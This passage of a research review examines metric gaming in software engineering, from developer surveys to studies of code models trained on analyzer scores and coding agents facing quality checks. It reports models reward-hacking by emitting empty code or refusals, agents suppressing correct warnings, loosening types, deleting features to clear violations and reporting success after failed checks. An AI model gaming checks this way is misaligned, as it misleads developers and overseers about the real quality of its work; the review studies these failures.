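| What are effective metrics for ship quality? | 1.8% | 96.5% |
| How effective are our quality gates? | 0.9% | 96.6% |

The first five questions in the table met the most opposition of all 145, and all five are about judging people. Hardly anyone objected to the questions about quality gates or the quality of a finished product. Engineers who opposed measurement in general would have objected to those too.

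The opponents were also a minority. About 115 people rated each question on average, so 22% is roughly 25 people, and even the most unpopular question had more supporters than opponents. Individual engineers were more interested than managers in how to measure productivity, with 77% against 57% rating the question at least worthwhile. This surprised Begel and Zimmermann. Perhaps some engineers thought a good measure would be fairer to them than their manager's opinion.

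Begel and Zimmermann attribute the opposition to fear of being ranked, because a ranking could affect an engineer's annual review and even lead to dismissal. That is plausible, but the rating scale didn't record reasons, and some people may have chosen "unwise" because they thought the question had no good answer. The survey also wasn't anonymous. The researchers matched replies to the employee database, so engineers who feared being judged had a reason to tone down their answers.

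Huijgens, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) later repeated the study at the bank ING. Their paper, *Questions for Data Scientists in Software Engineering*, reports that the questions were largely similar at the two companies.

Some engineers called research into productivity unwise, which suggests that they expected it to be used in their performance reviews, as Austin's account of measurement would predict. Their objection is not evidence of gaming.

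### Bonuses for finding bugs

Kaner and Bond report from experience in the field that some companies give testers bonuses for the number of bugs they find, or weigh that number heavily in decisions about promotions and raises. They don't name the companies or give figures, so this is expert testimony rather than a survey.

They propose ten questions to ask about any measure. One is how the number relates to what it is supposed to measure. Suppose four testers find 1, 51, 950 and 1,000 bugs. If equal gaps in the count meant equal gaps in ability, the second tester would be better than the first by as much as the fourth is better than the third. Few managers would believe that, so the count can at most rank the testers. Even that ranking may be wrong, because some testers contribute mainly by helping others find bugs, and a careful tester may be working on code that has none.

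Another of the ten questions, on side effects, is whether people who change how they work to raise the number by 20% also improve the underlying quality by 20%. If testers earn a bonus for reporting bugs, a tester loses money by helping colleagues. She can respond by looking for easy bugs instead. The bugs she reports are all real, so this is distortion rather than gaming, and a survey that asked whether she had manipulated her figures would miss it.

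Kaner and Bond think an imprecise measure can still be valuable when friends use it to coach each other, but that a measure needs more validation as the stakes rise. The engineers at Microsoft seem to have made a similar distinction, since they welcomed studies of the product but were wary of studies that could affect their jobs.

### Developers who find measures helpful

Earlier research by Cat Hicks, Carol Lee and Morgan Ramsey, summarised by Flournoy and colleagues, found that developers whose teams use measures generally see them as helpful. Developers who agreed with the choice of team measures also tended to rate their own productivity higher.

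Pluralsight, which published the researchers' white paper, *Healthy software metrics* (Lee, Ramsey and Hicks, 2023), sold a tool for measuring software teams. Lee also co-wrote the summary by Flournoy and colleagues, so that summary doesn't independently confirm the findings. Appfire, a vendor, cites data from 1,282 developers and over 15 hours of interviews in its guide to the same line of work, *Healthy metrics that build trust and boost team health*. According to Appfire, developers support tracking that helps them reflect, improve and get recognition, but they lose trust when companies use the data to judge them.

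The link between good use of metrics and productivity is weaker than the marketing suggests. *Developer Thriving* (Lee, 2023) presents a model in which healthy use of metrics is associated with higher productivity, partly through how well developers are thriving and how visible and valued their work is. The effect along that route is 0.05. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual, a developer whose team is one standard deviation better at using metrics would be only a twentieth of a standard deviation more productive by this route. The model includes other routes, so the total effect may be larger. But developers rated their own productivity, and those who feel productive may simply be happier with whatever their team measures.

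Selection could also make measures look more popular than they are. Teams that hated their measures may have dropped them, which would exclude their members from the developers "whose teams use measures". A developer can also find a dashboard helpful and still split a pull request to improve the numbers on it.

Flournoy and colleagues mention uncertainty about whether and how teams track measures, and concern that managers will measure the wrong things. Lee, Ramsey and Hicks (2023), in *Is Our Organization Actually Measuring Productivity?*, ask whether engineers agree with the measures their organisations prioritise, and whether leaders, managers and engineers would prefer different ones.

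A larger and more recent survey points to broad distrust of metrics, though the evidence is second-hand. Taradepan (2026), in *Top 16 Developer Experience Metrics Every Engineering Leader Should Track*, writes that 66% of the 24,534 developers JetBrains surveyed in 2025 don't believe current metrics reflect their contributions. The article appeared on the blog of Entelligence, a vendor that benefits if companies think they need better metrics. The result is compatible with the more favourable ones, because a measure can help a team find where work gets stuck and still be a poor record of what each person did.

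A measure can also be popular with engineers without being accurate. Engineers in LeadDev's survey considered cycle time the most useful measure of productivity, according to Flournoy and colleagues, who found in their own data that cycle time is noisy.

### Opinions about AI and code review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, and used an AI model to label the themes in a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. Some practitioners complain that AI agents write code faster than people can review it. Others think people may no longer need to review code at all, and others fear that developers will stop understanding their own programs.

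These disagreements matter for a company that counts reviews, because people don't agree on what a review is. Agarwal and colleagues also examined pull requests on GitHub to see whether agents' code gets less independent review than people's code. The answer depended on whether the developer who started the agent counted as a reviewer or as the author checking their own work. A company with a target for reviewed code could therefore improve its figure by counting that developer as a reviewer, without reviewing any more code.

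The documents can't show how common any of this is. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such writing over-represents vocal early adopters, contains vendors' advocacy, and may be partly written by AI. They treat it as argument rather than a record of what teams do.

### How far to trust the answers

People don't always describe their own work accurately, even when they have nothing obvious to hide. The 2024 study of security analyzers screened 1,263 people using a list that included some invented tools, and about 21% claimed to use one of them. Some were probably careless, and others may have wanted to qualify for the main survey. The researchers could remove these people because they knew the tools didn't exist, but a survey about gaming would have no similar way to identify false answers.

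The problems developers say they prioritize can also differ from the ones that cause failures. Christakis and Bird classified 256 urgent failures in Microsoft's online services and found that 65% were reliability errors. In their survey, developers ranked reliability ninth among 13 kinds of problem they wanted an analyzer to detect. This low ranking may not mean that they were indifferent to reliability, since only 30% thought an analyzer could have caught the reliability errors they met.

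Questions about gaming are harder, because an honest answer may be embarrassing or risky. Developers may hide their own gaming and exaggerate other people's. Suppose one person in a team of ten games a target, so the true rate is 10%, and the other nine know about it. A survey question about people's own behaviour could give a rate of 0% if that person denies it, while a question about colleagues' behaviour would give 90%, because the other nine would say yes. In the badge study, developers criticised their colleagues' motives but didn't admit to cheating.

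A developer who suppresses a false positive and one who hides a real defect would both answer yes to the question behind the 46%. *Making Software Metrics Useful* (2026) points out that psychologists had a similar problem, because single survey questions were not enough to predict behaviour and they needed broader estimates of the trait they were studying. A useful survey about gaming would also need several questions, covering whether the developer thought the warning was right, whether a manager was watching the count, and whether pay or promotion depended on it. None of these surveys reports all three, and none reports how often developers run AI tools just to meet a usage target.

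Researchers could make honest answers safer by using randomised response. Each developer secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether an individual yes is truthful, but researchers can estimate the overall rate. If 600 of 1,000 developers say yes, about 500 do so because of the coin. The other 100 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, which gives a rate of about 20%. This works only if people trust the method and follow the instructions, and it would still miss anyone who had convinced themselves they weren't gaming.

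## AI models trained or steered by analyzer scores

Surveys depend on what developers are willing to admit, but researchers studying an AI model that writes code can set the target themselves, read everything the model produces and repeat the experiment with a different target. Several groups have run such experiments with static analyzers. In two of them, models could earn full marks just by producing no warnings, and they learned to avoid writing code.

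### Reward and feedback

An analyzer's score can act on a model in two ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several programs for the same task, software scores them, and training adjusts the model so that it writes programs like the high-scoring ones more often. In GRPO, a common version of this method, a program's score counts only in comparison with the rest of its group:

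advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose seven of eight programs do the task but trigger a warning and score 0, while the eighth is empty and scores 1. The empty program has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training makes empty answers more likely and working ones less likely. The change lasts after training, when no analyzer is running.

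This procedure does not require the model to know that an empty program fails to do what was intended. Gaming, as defined for programmers, involves that knowledge, so "reward hacking", which describes only the result, is the safer term for what happens in training.

The other way is feedback, where the analyzer checks the model's code and a controlling program adds any warnings to the model's instructions and prompts it to revise the code. This doesn't change the model itself, which only responds to the text it is given, much as a developer responds to a failed quality gate.

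### REAL and the empty program

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called REAL. The researchers applied it to the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Their analyzer looks for security weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which an attacker alters a database query by typing commands into a form. For maintainability, it uses MyPy, which checks whether a Python program declares its data types and uses them consistently. The quality reward is 1 if the analyzer finds nothing and 0 otherwise.

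In early experiments, Yao and colleagues trained a model on this reward alone. It learned to produce trivial output, such as empty code or comments, which gives an analyzer nothing to report.

The model removes the code that the tool would have measured, which is the reverse of padding. Borg and colleagues considered this unrealistic for companies, which could lose customers by doing it, but the model in this experiment did not face that risk.

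Yao and colleagues' remedy was to add tests:

combined reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead. They average the two parts, so α is 0.5. In this invented example, the task is to add up a list of prices, and a model might write either of these:

```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)

def total(prices: list[float]) -> float:
    return 0.0
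```

The first program works, but MyPy can report that it doesn't declare its types, so it scores 0 for quality and 1 for the tests, or 0.5 overall. The second declares its types correctly but does nothing useful, so it also scores 0.5, with 1 for quality and 0 for the tests. If one of ten tests uses an empty list, whose correct total is zero, the second program passes that test and scores 0.55, more than the working program.

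So the combined reward gives the same score, 0.5, to a working program with one warning and a clean program that does nothing. A program that works and is clean scores 1. Whether that higher score is enough to steer the model away from useless programs depends on how often it can write one that earns it. If the model's attempts to solve the task all run, pass a share *p* of the tests on average, and are clean with probability *q*, they earn (*p* + *q*)/2 on average. That beats the useless program's 0.5 only if *p* + *q* is more than 1.

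Before training, the largest model solved 59% of the tasks in APPS+, a set of general programming problems, and 16% of its programs were clean. Those rates add up to 0.75. Partial credit for tests would raise that total and crashes would lower it, but useless programs may well have scored higher at that point.

### What the tests added

The model did not use that strategy. Yao and colleagues trained separate copies on tests alone, on quality alone and on both, then gave them new tasks. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models on APPS+, and for the largest on SafeSQL, a set of database tasks.

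| Model and tasks | Reward in training | Passes all tests | No warnings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, APPS+ | No training | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| | Tests | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| | Quality | 4% | 99.8% | 4% |
| | Tests and quality | 31% | 96% | 29% |
| Largest, APPS+ | No training | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| | Tests | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| | Quality | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| | Tests and quality | 67% | 92% | 62% |
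| Largest, SafeSQL | No training | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| | Tests | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| | Quality | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| | Tests and quality | 86% | 100% | 86% |

The combined reward gave the best results in the last column every time. The useless program was probably rare at the start, and training can only reinforce programs the model produces. The model could also earn the quality half of the reward while still passing the tests, for example by adding type declarations to a program it would have written anyway.

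When the smallest model was trained on quality alone, the analyzer found no problems in 518 of its 519 programs, but only 23 passed their tests, a pattern that reward hacking can produce. The same training barely reduced the largest model's share of working programs. Across three model sizes and three sets of tasks, training on quality alone lowered that share in eight of nine cases, mostly by a few points. The empty programs came from early experiments on a different dataset. They show that a quality reward can fail completely, but the later results show that it often doesn't.

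The SafeSQL rows show the opposite failure. With tests as the only reward, the largest model solved many more tasks, but the share of its programs without a detected weakness fell from 88% to 6%. This is the distortion Austin's model describes, with passing tests as the measured task and security as the neglected one.

Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same analyzer that supplied the reward, which makes the "No warnings" column hard to interpret. A program fails the check on APPS+ if a type declaration is missing, so the rise from 16% to 92% may largely mean that the model learned to declare types. Declaring types is useful, but it is a small part of what makes code maintainable.

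One example does show a real repair. Early in training, the smallest model pasted a user's input straight into a database query. Later it passed the input separately, so the database couldn't run it as a command. It got the query's logic right only after that. The analyzer's half of the reward also stopped rising sooner than the half for tests, which suggests that clean code was easier to learn than code that passes tests.

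The researchers also tried replacing the analyzer with security tests written for each task. On one benchmark, the analyzer found no weakness in 83% of the largest model's programs when that model was trained on the analyzer's verdicts, compared with 47% when it was trained on the security tests. This comparison is biased toward the analyzer-trained model because the analyzer also did the grading. That model's programs also passed the ordinary tests more often, 76% against 63%, a result that doesn't depend on the analyzer.

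### Refusals and shorter programs

A team at the University of Illinois had the same problem when training a model to write secure code. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon's CodeGuru as the analyzer and at first gave a response 1 if it passed every check and 0 if it failed any. The team observed reward hacking, in which models learned that "generating no code is always 'secure.'"

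Liu and colleagues' new rule gave the full reward only to responses containing code with no reported weakness. A refusal without code earned 0.8, and vulnerable code still earned nothing. They kept the reward for refusals high because a model should refuse malicious requests, and because they consider refusing better than writing vulnerable code.

Because a refusal earns 0.8, by this rule alone the model should write code only when it has more than an 80% chance of passing the analyzer, however harmless the request. If its code for some task is secure 70% of the time, for example, writing it earns only 0.7 on average. The team balanced this with other training tasks, including programming problems with tests and basic security questions on which a refusal earned nothing. They report that the finished model refused harmless requests less often than before, so the balance seems to have worked.

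Models can also write shorter programs rather than empty ones. In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained two models, each with about a billion parameters or fewer, on short Python problems. They rewarded the models for passing tests, for avoiding warnings from the analyzer Ruff, or for both. The combined reward gave the most stable results and reduced a bias towards shorter programs that worked less often.

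Such a bias could arise because every line of code is another chance to break a rule. When the score depends on the number of warnings, a model can improve its score by leaving out the check for bad input or a rarely used branch. These omissions would be harder to notice than an empty file, because the program looks finished and may pass a few tests.

### A quality reward that people agreed with

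Shorter code can also be better. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) found that a quality reward made programs shorter on average. Two of their three models also passed more tests, one slightly more and the other clearly more.

Their score gives credit for partial improvement, unlike the reward in REAL. They combined Pylint, MyPy and several other analyzers with checks of their own, covering complexity, unused code, security, speed and error handling. Each problem has a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 1 for a minor problem and 10 for a critical one. If W is the sum of the weights, then

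quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

A program with three minor problems scores 0.25, and fixing one of them raises the score to 0.33. REAL would give no reward until all the warnings were gone.

Quality made up half of the total reward, tests 30% and correct answer formatting 20%. The next table compares these weights with REAL's, assuming that every program runs and has the right format, and that the useless program fails every test.

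| Program | Quality alone (REAL) | Combined reward (REAL) | Robeyns and Aitchison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no problems | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works, one minor problem | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Works, two minor problems | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Does nothing, no problems | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In principle, this reward is easier to hack than REAL's because a useless program scores higher than a working one with two minor problems, but the models didn't collapse.

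| Model | Quality score, without and with the quality reward | Share of tests passed, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.77 → 0.88 | 57% → 69% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.86 → 0.89 | 60% → 61% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.79 → 0.86 | 31% → 22% |

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved with no loss of correctness, but the number of tests OLMo passed fell by more than a quarter. OLMo was the smallest of the three models and had the worst test results to begin with. The smallest model also had the largest fall in REAL's experiment with a quality reward. A model that seldom passes tests loses little by writing clean but incorrect code, so weak models may be the most prone to this kind of reward hacking, though four or five small models are little evidence for a general rule.

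To check for reward hacking, the researchers showed expert annotators pairs of programs from two versions of the Qwen model, one trained with the quality reward and one without. They randomized the order, didn't say which version wrote which program, and asked the annotators to click on the snippet of higher quality. The annotators chose the program from the quality-trained model in 125 of 159 pairs (78.6%).

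This is the best evidence in these studies that a model trained on analyzer scores wrote better code, because people judged the code without the analyzer. But the comparison covers only one model, and the researchers don't report how many annotators they used or how they chose them. If two people made all the choices, the 159 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem. The annotators also judged by reading, which makes type declarations and tidy names easier to notice than subtle bugs, and the researchers warn that some of the sample programs may contain bugs. In one sample, the quality-trained model's code computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and never uses it.

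The training tasks may have helped too. Robeyns and Aitchison used 200 problems, most of which gave the model deliberately poor code to improve. A model that starts with a working program may be less likely to produce an empty one.

### When warnings teach better than tests

A reward based on warnings alone can beat one based on tests. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked with diffusion models, which start from scrambled text and refine the whole program in several passes instead of writing it from beginning to end. On hard tasks, such a model may fail every test, so all its attempts score 0, the advantages are 0, and it learns nothing. Pylint's score still varies between failed programs, for example when one uses an undefined name.

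Researchers trained copies of a model called DiffuCoder on one reward at a time and counted a task as solved only if three separate attempts all passed the tests. HumanEval and MBPP contain short problems, while LiveCodeBench contains harder ones.

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| Pylint's score | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| The program parses | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |
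| The answer contains extractable code | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

Pylint's score ranks first among the rewards in every column. The researchers measured success with tests, so trivial programs would have counted as failures. But static analysis probably contributed little to the large gain on HumanEval, because a reward for merely producing code that software could extract did nearly as well there. On the other two benchmarks, the Pylint reward beat the test reward by less than a point. With a second model, Ouyang and colleagues found smaller benefits that depended on the benchmark.

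The more cautious reading is that warnings are a useful signal when tests give none. That would fit REAL's results on APPS+, where the smallest model solved more tasks with the combined reward than with tests alone, but the larger models didn't.

### Models that follow the analyzer too closely

Developers often ignore or suppress warnings they disagree with. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) report that models given warnings as feedback tend instead to follow them too readily.

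In the main method, called Steering, the analyzer Semgrep checks the program after every line. When it reports a problem, the controlling software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the instructions, and lets the model continue from there. Under the instructions, the model should follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

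One set of tasks, BaxBench, tests that condition. It requires the model to write a web server that listens on the address 0.0.0.0, which makes the server reachable from other machines. Semgrep has a rule against this because a server open to every machine is often a mistake. The model removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had interrupted it and the unguided program had worked, which Lunghi and colleagues call overcompliance.

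A server that listens only to its own machine is safe from outside attack because it can't do its job, just as REAL's empty program was clean because it did nothing. With Steering, the share of programs that attackers could exploit fell from 32% to 22% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models in the study. Over the same runs, the share that worked fell from 66% to 48%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 39% to 29%. With an older method that keeps revising a program until another analyzer, Bandit, reports nothing, only 2.4% of the same model's programs still worked.

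The models didn't always change their code to satisfy a warning. Another rule flags programs that fetch a web address chosen by the user, which many of the tasks required. DeepSeek kept the flagged behavior in 53% of the cases where that rule had interrupted it. So a model can ignore a warning that conflicts with the task, but telling it to put the task first doesn't make it do so reliably. Lunghi and colleagues advise filtering out such warnings before they reach the model.

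Whether a warning helped also depended on the repair. Python's standard tool for reading XML files is open to certain attacks, and replacing it with a safer version takes a small, mechanical change. Two of the three models gained more than they lost from that warning. Removing `eval`, a function that runs any text as code, usually means reorganizing the code around it. DeepSeek solved the security problem in 21 of 33 such cases and broke none of the programs. Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

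### Code that is clean but not secure

The researchers graded the results with independent checks, such as live attacks on the BaxBench servers. Grading with the analyzers would have made these findings hard to see. For RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag the solutions, the researchers asked another AI model to judge whether each program was secure. The table shows DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy. Self-Refine has the model criticize and revise its own work without an analyzer, and FDSP is the older method that repeats until Bandit reports no problems.

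| Method | Works | Works and no warnings | Works and judged secure | Output, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96% | 10% | 53% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 90% | 27% | 64% | 18.3 |
| FDSP | 78% | 54% | 66% | 9.8 |
| Steering | 82% | 57% | 64% | 1.7 |

Steering made good programs nearly six times as common by the analyzers' count, but about a fifth more common by the judge's. Self-Refine did just as well by the judge's count, which means much of the real gain didn't require an analyzer, although the model had to write far less text with Steering.

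The weaker models produced more working programs without warnings, but not clearly more that the judge considered secure. With Steering, the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs that worked and had no warnings rose from 19% to 44%, while the share that worked and were judged secure slipped from 35% to 31%, a fall that may be due to chance. Across four analyzer-guided methods and three models, the gain in working programs without warnings was statistically significant in all 12 comparisons, but the gain in working programs judged secure was significant in only two, both with DeepSeek.

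Lunghi and colleagues also looked at what happened each time a rule interrupted Steering. In 8.6% to 12.1% of these cases on RiskyPy, depending on the model, the warning was gone and the program worked but was insecure. They label these cases "silenced", which doesn't mean that the model hid anything. A program with an unrelated weakness gets the same label even if the model properly repaired the flagged line, so the range is an upper limit on how often a model satisfied the rule and left the danger in place.

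The AI judge's verdicts are also debatable. Two software engineers who labelled the same 50 programs agreed on only 33, mostly because one was stricter. The judge agreed with each of them a little more often than they agreed with each other. Its errors could explain a gap as wide as 12 against two only if they favored unguided programs quite strongly, but any single percentage could easily be several points off.

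Much of the remaining gap comes from what analyzers can't detect. On another benchmark, they flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. On RiskyPy, they flagged most working programs, and the judge considered 39% to 52% of those secure. A model that fixes everything these analyzers flag will miss most problems in the first case and make many needless changes in the second. These tasks involve single files, so the results don't show how an agent would behave in a real repository, where it might be able to change the analyzer's settings.

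### Revising a program or choosing among several

A feedback loop can also look better than it is because it calls the model several times. A developer could spend the same money generating several independent programs and keep the best. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared these two approaches, along with eight other techniques, on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls (four, eight or sixteen).

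The analyzer loop beat sampling by more than the margin of error on only one measure, the number of issues its own analyzer counted. A judge model rated the loop's code lower for all four models. Training methods that used an analyzer also had an advantage only on that analyzer's count, which gives some reason to doubt that an outside check would fully confirm the "No warnings" column in REAL's table.

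The sampling method also used an analyzer to help score the programs and pick the best one. Kadam therefore compares revising a program to improve its score with selecting a program that already scores well. Selection seems to do less damage, perhaps because every candidate was an attempt at the task, while a revision can be an attempt to remove a warning. But on two of the four models, the selected programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of candidates grew.

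On HumanEval+, a benchmark of short problems, the loop lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points, even though revised programs still had to pass the public tests. That figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the models had likely seen the problems in training, and revision has only a downside when the model has already memorized a good answer. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, none of the techniques changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

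Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on one model. One did better than sampling on the quality it was designed to improve, and 22 did worse. If none of the techniques differed from sampling, chance would still put one or two above the 95% interval and about as many below it. Chance could therefore explain the one success, but probably not most of the 22 failures.

These results come from a single-author preprint and need independent confirmation. A judge model's opinion of code may also differ from a programmer's, and judge models are known to favor longer answers. The same paper reviews 628 earlier studies, which Kadam selected from 6,942 records with the help of a language model. He checked each of the model's decisions himself, but no second person did. The review helps explain why such comparisons are scarce, since only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other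 than the one their technique was meant to improve.

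## What coding agents do in repositories that have quality checks

The researchers who trained or steered models with analyzer scores chose those scores themselves. A coding agent in an ordinary project has to work with the checks already there, usually a build, some tests and perhaps an analyzer, and nobody has trained it on that project's warning count. Like human teams, these agents loosen type checks, delete code that breaks a rule and report success after a check has failed. There is much less evidence that they do any of this to reach a score.

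### Why an agent might game a check

Models learn to program largely from code that people wrote, including its warning suppressions. An agent may therefore silence a warning simply because programmers often did so in similar places.

The way an agent works also favours edits that make a check pass. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent changes the code, runs the build and the tests, and repeats this until it treats the task as complete. The agent keeps working when a check fails, but it can stop while there are still problems that no check reports. The paper cites a benchmark by Shang and others in which three coding agents repaired tests. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked what the program was now supposed to do.

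An agent may still game quality checks even though, unlike the employee in Austin's model, it has no salary or reputation to protect. The developer who runs it may have a target, as at the company that asked for twice as many pull requests, and training may already have made the model more likely to give answers that pass checks. Open-source developers also suppress correct warnings, even when no pay depends on the number of warnings.

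### Suppressions and loosened types

Nobody appears to have counted the suppression comments in agents' pull requests or the analyzer settings that agents have loosened, so there is no measure of how often agents suppress warnings on their own initiative.

Coding agents have opportunities to hide analyzer warnings. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) classified 213 pull requests by agents and 221 by people, and found that 12.7% of the agents' pull requests were for refinement and optimization, compared with 3.2% of the people's. It gives clearing an analyzer's warnings as an example of the tedious work that developers hand over to agents. Researchers could count the hidden warnings fairly easily. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), researchers ran analyzers on code immediately before and after AI-written commits in more than 6,000 repositories. If they ran the analyzers again and ignored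 all suppressions, the difference between the two sets of results would show how many warnings each commit had hidden.

The closest existing evidence concerns types. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of data each value holds, and the compiler checks that the program uses it consistently. Declaring a value as `any` switches the check off for that value, as in this invented example:

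```typescript
function total(order: any) {
    return order.price * order.quantity;
}
```

If another part of the program passes in an order with no quantity, the compiler reports nothing and the total is meaningless.

Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 type-related pull requests by agents with 269 by people. Agents added `any`, which bypasses the compiler's type checks, an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 for people. Agents also made more use of other constructs that bypass these checks. Lee and colleagues had expected agents to exploit the type system to get past checks instead of solving the problem, and they conclude that agents prioritize getting code to compile over using sound types.

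The counts don't establish that. The agents' pull requests also used about twice as many kinds of advanced type feature, including safe ones, so they may just have contained more typed code. The study's effect size implies a standard deviation of about six, so a few pull requests with dozens of `any` declarations could account for much of the gap between the averages. The agents also differed from one another, and GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it.

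Lee and colleagues also worry that reviewers let these problems through, because projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the people's. But they also report that projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' and 2.6% of the people's. If all four figures describe the same pull requests, most of the people's had received no decision, and projects accepted about 91% of the people's decided pull requests and 52% of the agents'. That would be evidence against the worry that reviewers are too lenient with agents.

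### An agent that may repair or suppress

Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) built *CodeCureAgent*, an agent that is explicitly allowed to suppress warnings, which makes its choices easy to count. The first part of the agent reads the surrounding code and the documentation for the rule that triggered the warning, and decides whether the warning is correct. The second part repairs the code or silences the warning, usually with a comment at the end of the line. A controlling program accepts the change if the project builds, the warning is gone, no new warnings have appeared and the tests pass.

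Joos and colleagues tested an agent using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, on 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 Java projects. The agent classified 304 warnings as false positives and silenced all but one of those. One of the researchers then checked 291 decisions by hand, one for each rule in the sample.

| The agent's decision | Checked | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning is correct, so repair the code | 191 | 186 | 5 |
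| The warning is a false positive, so suppress it | 100 | 81 | 19 |

Most of the agent's errors were therefore suppressions of correct warnings. The researcher judged 205 of the 291 warnings to be correct, and the agent suppressed 19 of those, or about 9%. The controlling program can't catch these mistakes, because a suppressed warning disappears from the report and the comment that suppresses it doesn't break the build or the tests.

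These look like misjudgements rather than attempts to avoid work. Joos and colleagues attribute nearly all of the wrong decisions, in both directions, to the model contradicting information it had or having too little. The agent also has to decide whether a warning is right before it tries to repair anything, so failed repairs can't influence that decision. An ordinary coding agent could attempt a repair, fail several times and then add the comment.

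The 19 in 100 is lower than the 27–34% of suppressions that hid correct warnings in the Java projects Liargkovas and colleagues studied, but the figures are only loosely comparable. The agent can count a warning as a false positive because the developer broke the rule on purpose, and a sample with one warning per rule gives rare rules as much weight as common ones.

### Deleting the feature that broke the rule

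An agent can also clear a violation by deleting the code that contains it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 violations in 25 pull requests to copies of ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature that broke one or more of the project's rules, for example by making code that handles data depend on the website's code.

Three of Anthropic's Claude models worked on every pull request five times in each of three set-ups. In the first, the agent reviewed the change and fixed any problems it found. In the second, a commercial checker gave it the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. In the third, the checker also reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request added. The table shows in how many of the 125 runs the agent repaired the code and in how many it removed a new file or, in a few cases, the file's contents.

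| Model | No checker | Checker | Checker that reports deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | 35 repaired, 13 removed | 89 repaired, 19 removed | 107 repaired, 7 removed |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 59 repaired, 31 removed | 92 repaired, 29 removed | 118 repaired, 2 removed |
| Fable 5.1 (largest) | 56 repaired, 44 removed | 108 repaired, 17 removed | 125 repaired, 0 removed |

If every violation that disappeared counted as a success, the removals would count too. Without a checker, Fable would then score 80% to Sonnet's 72%, although Fable made slightly fewer real repairs. The removals resemble the empty programs that models learned to write when training rewarded them only for producing no warnings.

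The checker's findings don't seem to have caused the deletions, however. Across the three models, agents removed the feature in 88 of 375 runs without a checker and in 65 when a checker reported only violations. Fable also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests that contained no violations. Telling an agent to review new code and fix any problems seems to be enough to make it delete some of that code, whether or not it has a violation count to reduce. A human reviewer might also reject a feature that breaks the project's architecture, but would normally return it to its author instead of deleting it.

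Reporting file deletions made them rare, but agents could still remove a feature without removing a file. In two of the Python pull requests, the forbidden dependency came with a validator, which is code that rejects bad input. Across the whole study, agents deleted the validator but kept its file in 21 runs. Eight of those runs used the full checker, which detects only missing or emptied files.

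Haiku, the smallest model, also treated the checker's list as complete. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs with the checker, Haiku fixed only that call. Without the checker, it fixed all four every time. This is distortion in Austin's sense, because the reported problem drew attention away from three identical ones.

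Wynter's company sells the checker. The agents had no compiler and couldn't run tests, and when she later built the code, some of the repaired code didn't compile or no longer had its feature. Excluding those cases lowers the last column to 86, 113 and 116 real repairs. The agents also couldn't edit the projects' rule files, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have changed the rules.

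### Code that grows when nobody asks for more

Agents tend to write more code than they need even when no formula rewards it. Kadam summarises SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most sequences of extensions, the code became more verbose and its structure more eroded. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python repositories, and twice as eroded.

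Asking the agents for good code made the first version better but didn't slow the decline. Unless asked, agents may seldom aim for readability. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) found a word related to readability in only about 0.3% of agents' commit messages, although a commit can make code clearer without mentioning it.

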